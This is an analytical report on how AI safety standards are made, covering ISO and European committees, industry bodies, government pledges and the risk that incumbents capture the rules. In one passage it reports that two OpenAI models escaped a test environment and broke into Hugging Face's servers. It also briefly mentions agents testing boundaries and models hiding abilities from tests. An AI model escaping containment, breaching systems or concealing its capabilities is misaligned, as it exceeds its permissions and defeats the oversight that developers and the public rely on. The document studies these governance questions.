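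The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later changed the programme. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. In the same article, Lenox said the industry was becoming cleaner overall, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. According to the Tuck School of Business, the industry also changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks of compliance and set up a system to discipline and help members that fell short. King says his and Lenox's research contributed directly to these changes, and reports later evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has an interest in claiming this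 influence, and because several things changed at once, the later evidence can't isolate the effect of the sanctions.

Antitrust law helps explain why the sanctions came late. King and Lenox note that it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, avoided this problem with the help of a government regulator. INPO assesses its members' plants itself. Twice it passed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO didn't have to fine or expel anyone. Its private criticism was hard to ignore because operators knew the regulator could close a plant.

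Responsible Care, sponsored by one trade association and backed by about 180 companies, remained the only significant proposal in its industry even as outside criticism changed its content. Its codes may have been too loose to provoke a rival. A company that wanted a milder standard could set modest targets under the existing one, whereas a forest owner who disliked the FSC's rules had to find another body.

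### Which cases resemble AI safety

Responsible Care is the closest parallel, because one AI developer's accident could hurt the whole industry. Customers and governments also find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones, so the careless ones could hide behind a weak standard, as King and Lenox describe. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, while the chemical association had 180 members, so each developer has more at stake in the group's reputation and is easier to notice if it doesn't join.

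Checking whether a standard works would be harder. American factories have to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare members of the association with non-members without its help. AI developers have no equivalent public measure of harm avoided. A standard that required them all to report incidents in the same form would inform the public and allow outsiders to test every later standard.

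The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a weaker model for AI than it looks, because the AI industry largely lacks two of the conditions behind INPO's success. Most American nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded it, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor win customers. They also answered to a regulator that could close their plants. AI developers compete fiercely, and a private AI body without a regulator behind it could threaten members with little except publicity.

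Rival standards can arise in AI safety much as they do in forest certification. A developer that finds a strict standard too costly can help found a milder one, provided that customers and regulators accept both. ANSI limits how many seats producers can hold on the bodies that write safety standards. This protects the text from control by producers, but it may also give them a reason to leave. Leaving would be less rewarding if a buyer or government named the requirements it will accept instead of just asking for "a recognised standard".

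The NIST competitions are a useful model for designing tests. Researchers could submit methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, try to defeat one another's methods and publish the results, and a neutral agency could then choose among the methods. This would suit questions such as whether a model can hide an ability from a test, but not how much risk is acceptable, because researchers cannot prove a risk threshold wrong by attacking it. Developers would still have to settle thresholds by bargaining or leave them to governments.

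The wireless cases, which concern compatibility standards, have less in common with AI safety, but they show how compromise can change a standard. The sponsors of 802.11n won votes by adding optional features, which made the standard longer but left its core intact. Similar bargaining over a safety standard could make requirements optional, and a developer could then claim to comply while skipping the most important tests.

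## AI developers in formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC write international AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC write the standards that support the EU's AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. In the United States, INCITS has called for participants in a project on the risks of frontier AI. Large technology companies have a strong presence in SC 42 and JTC 21, but its extent is hard to measure because official records mostly identify people by country rather than employer.

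### Countries and employers on SC 42

SC 42 first met in April 2018. Its April 2026 meeting in Singapore drew more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, lists SC 42's officers by national body, so the list doesn't show their employers. In November 2024 the chair came from the United States, and the convenors, who run the working groups, came from 11 countries. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that the chair was a vice president in the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei and that many convenors represented companies, including Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. A chair is supposed to be neutral, so the employer alone doesn't show whose interests the chair served. Convenors have more direct influence on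 a text because they judge when their group has reached consensus.

A sponsor can also reach SC 42 without going through a national body, because outside organisations with category A liaison status can submit proposals. The committee had 19 such liaisons in 2024.

Most of SC 42's work concerns AI in general. Its projects in late 2025 included guidance on human oversight, a framework for reporting incidents, guidance on the risks of generative AI and a specification for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO and IEC texts often remained recommendations because of lobbying by technology companies, since "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Lobbying may be a cause, but the limit on negative votes would favour less demanding texts even without it, because the voting countries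 have very different AI industries and laws.

### How many people on JTC 21 work for industry

JTC 21 does not publish a membership list, and its code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people others described as members, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages.

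It found 143 people. Of these, 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups. Representatives of corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the total.

The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, and their list was incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the count covered at most about 70% of them. Differences in who mentions the committee online could also distort the count in either direction, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect such a bias. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so, and some companies may tell their staff to keep quiet.

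The European Commission accepted in that response that industry was in the majority. But in February 2026 it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform for members, and the Commission gave no response rate.

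The two claims may conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on how consultants are classified. The table classifies Corporate Europe Observatory's own 143 people both ways.

| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Counted with industry | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Counted as independent | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

A consultant may be working for a technology company, a small firm or no particular client, and doesn't have to disclose clients publicly. The Commission has no official data on affiliations either, since the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, still listed the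 committee's composition and minutes among the unresolved issues.

More than half of the corporate representatives in the count came from European companies, most of which had one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Corporate Europe Observatory names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, though it gives the employers of only some of the 54. The frontier developers it names are large, long-established companies with many other products to certify, so they would have reason to follow JTC 21 even if they trained no frontier models.

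### National votes and shared employers

National delegations, not individual experts, vote on JTC 21's drafts. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that some companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. One expert described people from seven countries who expressed similar views and said "they all have the same line manager".

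Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Industry held 30 of 52 places in the Netherlands and more than half in France and the United Kingdom. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A delegation leader has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can influence it beforehand and choose how firmly to argue for it.

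The headcount therefore gives a poor estimate of a company's influence. Four people out of 143 is less than 3%, but their employer could affect four national votes if each of them helped to settle a different country's position, or only one if all four sat on the same national committee.

### A smaller group of writers

Few of the people on these committees write any text. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote text.

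On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new proposals that fell outside the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Such proposals must wait until the relevant working group has dealt with public comments on the standards the Commission requested. Two weeks later the boards asked JTC 21 to give six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if it passes the public enquiry.

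CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the decision as a temporary measure to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. The working groups still receive each draft for information and final comments, and the public enquiry stays open to everyone. But when a draft skips the final vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, so an outsider who finds a serious fault may have to wait for a revision.

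CEN and CENELEC did not announce the size of the group. If it has eight members, a company with four of 200 registered experts would have 2% of the committee, but a single seat would give it 12.5% of the drafting group. Choosing people who are already active favours organisations that can afford to take part, but it doesn't exclude critics, since the few civil society experts on JTC 21 are active in its working groups. Most of the people who lost the right to write text because of the decision probably weren't writing any.

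Whether a smaller group works faster depends on what caused the delay. The December 2025 edition from ETUC reports that Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, which a smaller group doesn't supply. If the cause was bargaining, a smaller group could help because fewer people can hold out. The working group on risk management had to go through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft, a sign that bargaining also played a part. The first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so by the ordinary route. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting.

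Some experts objected to the boards' decisions, and the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

### What taking part costs

A national body's membership fee is a minor expense for a multinational. The time needed to participate is a greater burden. The trade union confederation's representative said that attending meetings and combining members' feedback was a full-time job. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Experts also usually pay for their own travel. Most experts in an Ada Lovelace Institute study identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

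The Commission considers funding a smaller problem. Its 2025 evaluation of European standardisation found that EU grants covered most of the costs of the four organisations it funds to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. These organisations, which cannot vote, share an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards in every subject. The trade unions' share is €366,000, which would pay for fewer than four specialists at €100,000 a year each, and JTC 21 alone has five working groups.

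Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This role gives it more influence than its share of the membership alone would, which weakens the claim that large companies control every stage.

The four organisations have no automatic right to take part in international work at ISO and IEC, and a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that taking part would require them to double their resources. A multinational can send the same expert to both committees, and what the expert learns in one is useful in the other.

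Drafting may cost a large developer even less than attending. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a project often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its own internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to spend to follow it. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, such a company has a low cost of drafting and a private gain that the other volunteers lack.

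### What the law adds to a text

The legal presumption in favour of providers that follow a standard begins only after the Commission has assessed the finished text and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. As of February 2026, the Commission had cited no standard for the AI Act.

The presumption of conformity makes it more valuable for a company to have its own practice written into the standard. Suppose a company would pay 2 to follow a standard based on its own practice, 10 to follow one based on a rival's, and 6 to prove that it complies with the law without using a standard. If the Commission cites the rival's standard, the company would prove compliance itself and pay 6, so it would save 4 if its own standard were cited instead. If submitting a draft raised the chance of that by 50 percentage points, the draft would be worth up to 2. If no law backed either standard, the company could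 ignore its rival's and pay nothing.

The dispute over JTC 21's quality management standard shows how much can depend on citation. SC 42 had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, edited by a Microsoft employee. An expert on both committees described a "big push" from large American companies to use it for the AI Act. Others objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act, finding that it treated risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

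The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of causing such delays on purpose, to keep the work at ISO. That is hard to establish, because companies that sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have argued the same way. The experts eventually went through the international text line by line, kept what fitted the Act and wrote a separate European standard, prEN 18286.

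In late 2025, the European draft standard on quality management was out for comment. So was ISO/IEC 42001, because CEN and CENELEC were considering adopting it unchanged. A company can follow both, but JTC 21 intends only the European standard to carry the legal presumption of conformity for quality management.

The power to refuse citation also limits what a sponsor can gain by capturing a committee. The Commission reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can consider writing "common specifications" instead. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after citation. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, a group of academics wants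 the Commission to go further and preside over the drafting of some digital standards, though they think the present system works well for interoperability and minimum health and safety protection.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk AI should begin only once standards and other support were available. Under such a rule, a company that expects the duties to be expensive benefits from each month a draft standard is late, so it has less reason to compromise in committee. The law that took effect in July 2026 instead moved the duties to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the dates are fixed, a company no longer gains extra time when a standard is late.

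The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, the Act relies for now on a code of practice. JTC 21's standards therefore affect a frontier developer mainly when it, or a customer, puts a model into a high-risk product.

American states have used standards more loosely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they take national and international standards into account, but it doesn't presume that a developer who follows a standard is safe. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was closer to the European approach. It would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models, which would give them a reason to try to influence the standard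 that body used.

### The American project on frontier AI

The US project, INCITS 594202x, is titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. It covers the most advanced general-purpose systems, which might help someone create a cyber or biological threat. ANSI announced the project in June 2026 and invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join.

ANSI named neither the organisation that submitted the project nor the people working on it. It quoted the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, in support of the project. The Forum's head was due to moderate a session on the project in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The chair of INCITS's AI committee, who runs the company CertientAI, spoke for INCITS. The Forum clearly backs the project and may well have submitted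 it, but its public support isn't enough to show that it did.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) had already contributed to formal standards work by sending NIST comments in September 2025 on its outline of a standard for testing and evaluation. The outline came from a NIST project that prepares early "zero drafts" of AI standards. When a government agency writes the first draft, developers don't have to volunteer to write it, but they also don't get the chance to.

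An international counterpart to the American project would probably go to SC 42. ISO's (2026) list of new proposals before its committees in August 2026 included drafts on AI in tourism and in space systems, but no SC 42 ballot on frontier AI. One could have been proposed at another time. SC 42's guidance on generative AI risks overlaps with the American project but isn't limited to the most capable models.

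Overlapping standards projects can divide costs differently. An ISO proposal form for a standard on generative AI risks argues that no existing standard defines who is responsible for what, and that it is inefficient to hold organisations responsible for risks at stages they can't control. How the standard divides responsibility will decide whether the developer of a model or the company building on it pays for a given test.

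If the American project finishes first, the United States could offer the text to SC 42, whose members would then amend a finished document. ISO/IEC 42001 had the same advantage in Europe. The Commission rejected it for the quality management requirement, but the experts still used it as their point of comparison.

### Company frameworks as ready-made drafts

Most frontier developers have already written rules for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The Frontier Model Forum later counted 12 major developers that had published one.

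These frameworks aren't proposals in the strict sense, because no developer submitted its framework to a committee, asked others to vote for it or needed anyone's consent to change it. Twelve frameworks can coexist without competing. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't arise either, because one company's framework doesn't fulfill another's promise.

Developers' safety frameworks compete when a standards committee has to choose a single text. In a report on risk categories and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledged that the frameworks differ in their risks, threat models and thresholds, and surveyed what they had in common. If 12 frameworks fell into three families of six, four and two, the effective number of positions, which weights each family by its size, would be 144/(36 + 16 + 4), or about 2.6. A committee could agree on most of the standard's structure quickly and still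 spend years on the thresholds.

Developers that have built tests around their own frameworks may be slow to accept a rival's, as Simcoe's IETF results suggest. The Forum's survey may help by identifying points of agreement before anyone submits a draft, but the committee's record would then show little of the developers' disagreements.

The INCITS project's scope fits this account. The Forum says frameworks are most useful for risks to public safety and security that a frontier model makes worse than existing tools do, and ANSI describes the project in similar terms. A framework standard could require little change from the Forum's members if it mostly records their current practice. Once the text is published, readers can check whether it requires anything that some members don't already do.

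### How a benchmark reaches ISO

Governments can also bring test methods into formal standards. Singapore is promoting a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would standardize ways to test generative AI, including benchmarks and red teaming. Two Singaporean government agencies co-hosted the SC 42 meeting that considered it.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the chatbot safety benchmark AILuminate, has worked on testing with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation since 2024. A consortium with such a partner doesn't have to sponsor an ISO draft itself, because a national body can. The partnership makes it plausible that MLCommons's methods influenced Singapore's draft, but doesn't establish that the draft adopts the benchmark.

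A standard could specify how to choose a benchmark's questions, run the test and report the results, without including the questions themselves. If ISO published the questions, developers could train models on the answers. Models can also become too capable for the questions long before a committee revises them. A standard that covers only the method would last longer. It would also let rival benchmarks qualify, so their makers would have less reason to fight over the text.

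## AI developers' own standards bodies and joint pledges

Countries hold the votes in ISO and European committees, so it is hard to tell which company is behind a position. Developers also set up their own bodies and sign pledges that governments arrange, and in these they act under their own names. The main examples since 2023 range from a funded organisation with staff to a one-page pledge. The most ambitious was still at the planning stage in December 2026.

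### The Frontier Model Forum, Seoul and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share research and good practice on the safety of their most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, and members must fund staff and joint work. The Forum publishes reports and supports formal projects such as INCITS 594202x, but it doesn't certify anyone or bind its members to a single standard.

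The British and South Korean governments arranged the Seoul commitments, in which 16 companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Four more, including Nvidia, signed later. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below limits it set itself, so signing required almost no agreement with competitors. Fulfilling the promise took more effort, and the Forum's count of 12 developers with a published framework suggests that several signatories had not produced one.

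The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was more demanding. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission after consulting about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that refuse must still comply and find their own way to prove it.

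More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright. The safety chapter is probably the most expensive for a frontier developer to follow, so the cost of safety doesn't explain why xAI refused the other two.

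### A standards authority that three developers planned

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that Hassabis wanted the United States to lead the body, and that it would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and nearly all of those that deal with the public must belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

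An industry-funded tester is attractive when the government's own testers are short of money. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some of the people planning the new body believe it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Developers have the money, the computing power and many of the specialists. However, they would also be paying the organisation that judges them, which is why it matters to the comparison with FINRA that FINRA has a federal supervisor.

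At first that supervision seemed likely. Analysts wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's proposal, that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator of this kind. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order, but that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved.

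Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

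They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable, it would

- support outside organisations that test models before release,
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents,
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, and
- decide who is qualified to audit a model or a developer.

The planners disagreed about whether the Authority should also run tests itself. Their possible chief executives included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was on the shortlist for chair. Paul Christiano, a potential scientific adviser, advises CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would have had ties to both a government tester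 and a company being tested. 李 noted that the planners had not yet approached some of the candidates.

Most of this detail comes from a single news report with anonymous sources. Stan (2026) repeated it on 28 September in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but said that The Next Web had not verified it and that the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. In its own statement, OpenAI confirms only that the three companies were working on a standards body.

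One news aggregator has since reported that the Authority formally launched, but the better sources don't support this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished on 2 December, reviews events since Amodei's September essay. It lists the developers' appeals and a voluntary accord at the White House, finds "no new laws, no real enforcement", and mentions no new standards body. It would probably have mentioned a launch by three of the world's best-known AI companies. The Authority is therefore best treated as a plan as of early December 2026, when its launch date had not yet arrived.

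### An alliance that grew fivefold in a week

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Within days Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to build and share security tools for AI. It launched on 27 July with roughly two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports nearly 40 members at the launch, which would mean membership roughly tripled instead of growing fivefold.

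On 4 August the Alliance proposed a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Organisations would confidentially report incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and recommend safeguards against recurring failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* adds that the draft prioritises learning over blame or enforcement, and that no single vendor would control the findings.

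Near misses may be the most useful part. A security specialist told the magazine that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the attempt never makes the news, but other companies running similar systems need to know about it.

Members also donated software. Microsoft gave PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. Amazon gave a language for writing access rules, and Okta and Palo Alto Networks gave tools for identifying and monitoring agents. Much of this software already existed, so contributing it took little extra work.

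Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Alliance by 4 August. In October they were still not members, and neither was Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). By then the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, was running the Alliance. The Alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, and "hundreds and hundreds" more were waiting for the foundation to vet them.

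The Open Secure AI Alliance had members and shared tools, while the Authority did not exist. In early September, *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Alliance's site, still presented its reporting scheme, SAFE, as a request for comments. None of the later coverage reports a finished version.

### Pledges to presidents and a king

Two governments collected signatures from AI companies that autumn. On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the process, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility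 Accord* (2026). The one-page Accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

On 9 November ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting that President Macron hosted. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

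Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and test methods. Developers also promised to publish their models' known risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models and create ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Results that aren't sensitive would go into a public repository in a standard format. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. The Call sets no shared limits on risk and doesn't say who will draft the standards.

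Attending such a meeting is weaker evidence of support than signing. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone sent leaders to the Paris discussions but are not among the six signatory countries. The same caution applies to the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they helped develop the text, which says developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape regulation, and the table below omits them because no list of signatures has been published.

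### Which companies belong to what

The table covers 11 companies that develop AI models or helped start one of the bodies. A dash means the company is not a known participant, not that it refused.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul | EU code | Alliance | Planned Authority | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed | – | Planner | Signed | Signed |
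| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed | – | Planner | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Founder | Signed | Signed | – | Planner | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | Founder | Signed | Signed | Member | – | – | Signed |
| Amazon | Member | Signed | Signed | Member | – | – | – |
| Meta | Member | Signed | Refused | – | – | Signed | – |
| xAI | – | Signed | One chapter | Member, through SpaceX | – | Signed | – |
| Nvidia | – | Signed later | – | Founder, SAFE drafter | – | Signed | – |
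| Mistral | – | Signed | Signed | Member | – | – | Signed |
| Cohere | – | Signed | Signed | – | – | – | Signed |
| Hugging Face | – | – | – | SAFE drafter | – | – | Signed |

Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the same six of the seven columns. Google and Microsoft appear in five each. Frontier developers sponsor only the Forum and the planned Authority. Governments organised the three pledges and the EU code, and most of the companies that drafted SAFE sell chips, network equipment or security software.

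The two camps overlap, most clearly at Microsoft, which founded the Forum with the three companies behind the Authority, joined Nvidia's Alliance and signed the Paris Call. According to an earlier TechCrunch report that Tech.eu cites, Google and OpenAI signed the open letter supporting open-source AI from which the Alliance grew.

Both the Authority and the Alliance plan to deal with incident reports. Only the Authority would set rules for auditors and for testing before release, and only the Alliance shares software, so a developer could use both without contradiction.

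The apparent balance between the Authority and the Alliance depends on which companies are counted. With three companies behind the Authority and 120 in the Alliance, the effective number of camps is about 1.05, where 1 would mean a single camp and 2 an even split. Among the 11 companies in the table, three are behind the Authority and six are in the Alliance, which gives 1.8. Weighting companies by the capability of their models would shift the balance further towards the Authority.

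### Protection for incumbents

Critics of the developers' plans suspect that large companies are writing rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, used the phrase "regulatory capture" about the plan that Amodei published on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. In a post that Ya Libnan quotes, Sacks replied that big laboratories can absorb these fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

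If an assessment costs $5 million a model, a laboratory with one model family pays $5 million, while a supplier with 40 custom models pays $200 million, perhaps out of far less revenue. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* describes this mechanism, though here it works through entry and exit instead of the market price.

Most of the difference disappears if the supplier has built all 40 models on one that has already passed, and the rule requires a new assessment only when the supplier's changes add dangerous abilities. A threshold could also exempt weak models. Both remedies carry risk, since safety advocates point out that users can download small models and strip out their safeguards. Sacks's objection is strong against a rule that treats every model alike, but much weaker if the rule depends on what each model can do.

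The Authority's planners seem to favour assessing only models above a capability threshold. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that the Authority might cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models to assess. Exemption would spare these developers the early cost of assessment, but could leave them out while others settle rules they may later have to follow. Some people in the industry fear this will happen, especially to developers of open models.

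Nvidia also has commercial interests. It sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs a model, so it probably earns more when many companies build models than when three do. The Alliance argues on its site that open models spread competition to chips, applications and services and keep the benefits of AI widely shared. That may be true, and the argument also serves Nvidia's interests. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on open and closed models.

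The Alliance's open membership is its best defence against the charge that one company controls it. Any organisation in industry, research or government can apply, and anyone can comment publicly on SAFE. But the Linux Foundation vets applicants, and Weatherford said that some companies or organisations might not be welcome. When asked why OpenAI wasn't a member, he said only that several big companies hadn't signed and that many applicants were still waiting. It isn't known whether OpenAI applied, declined or was never interested.

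### When agreement becomes a cartel

Three of the leading AI developers, which compete with each other, are planning to decide jointly how everyone should test models before selling them. They could be accused of forming a cartel, and how fair that is depends on what they agree to. A common format for reporting incidents would leave each company free to build and sell what it likes. Rules about who may audit a model could shut out a competitor if customers insisted on an approved auditor. Limits on how capable a model may be would come closest to what cartels do, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their best products.

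OpenAI has proposed limits of that last kind. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models better, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct piece a geometric average probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. The score also depends on the test text, so whoever picks that text influences which developer reaches the limit first.

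In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings, used a safety standard to block a competing product. They learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the antitrust immunity for lobbying a government didn't protect the steel conduit makers, even though many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law.

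A 2004 federal law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. This gives the Authority's planners a legal reason, as well as a political one, to admit outsiders, publish their drafts and allow appeals. The companies' lack of protection also strengthens the case for a government role. FINRA can discipline brokers without much fear of antitrust suits largely because Congress authorised such bodies and a federal agency approves their rules. Zuckerberg and Huang may have helped produce a body with less public supervision than the one they objected to when they opposed the executive order.

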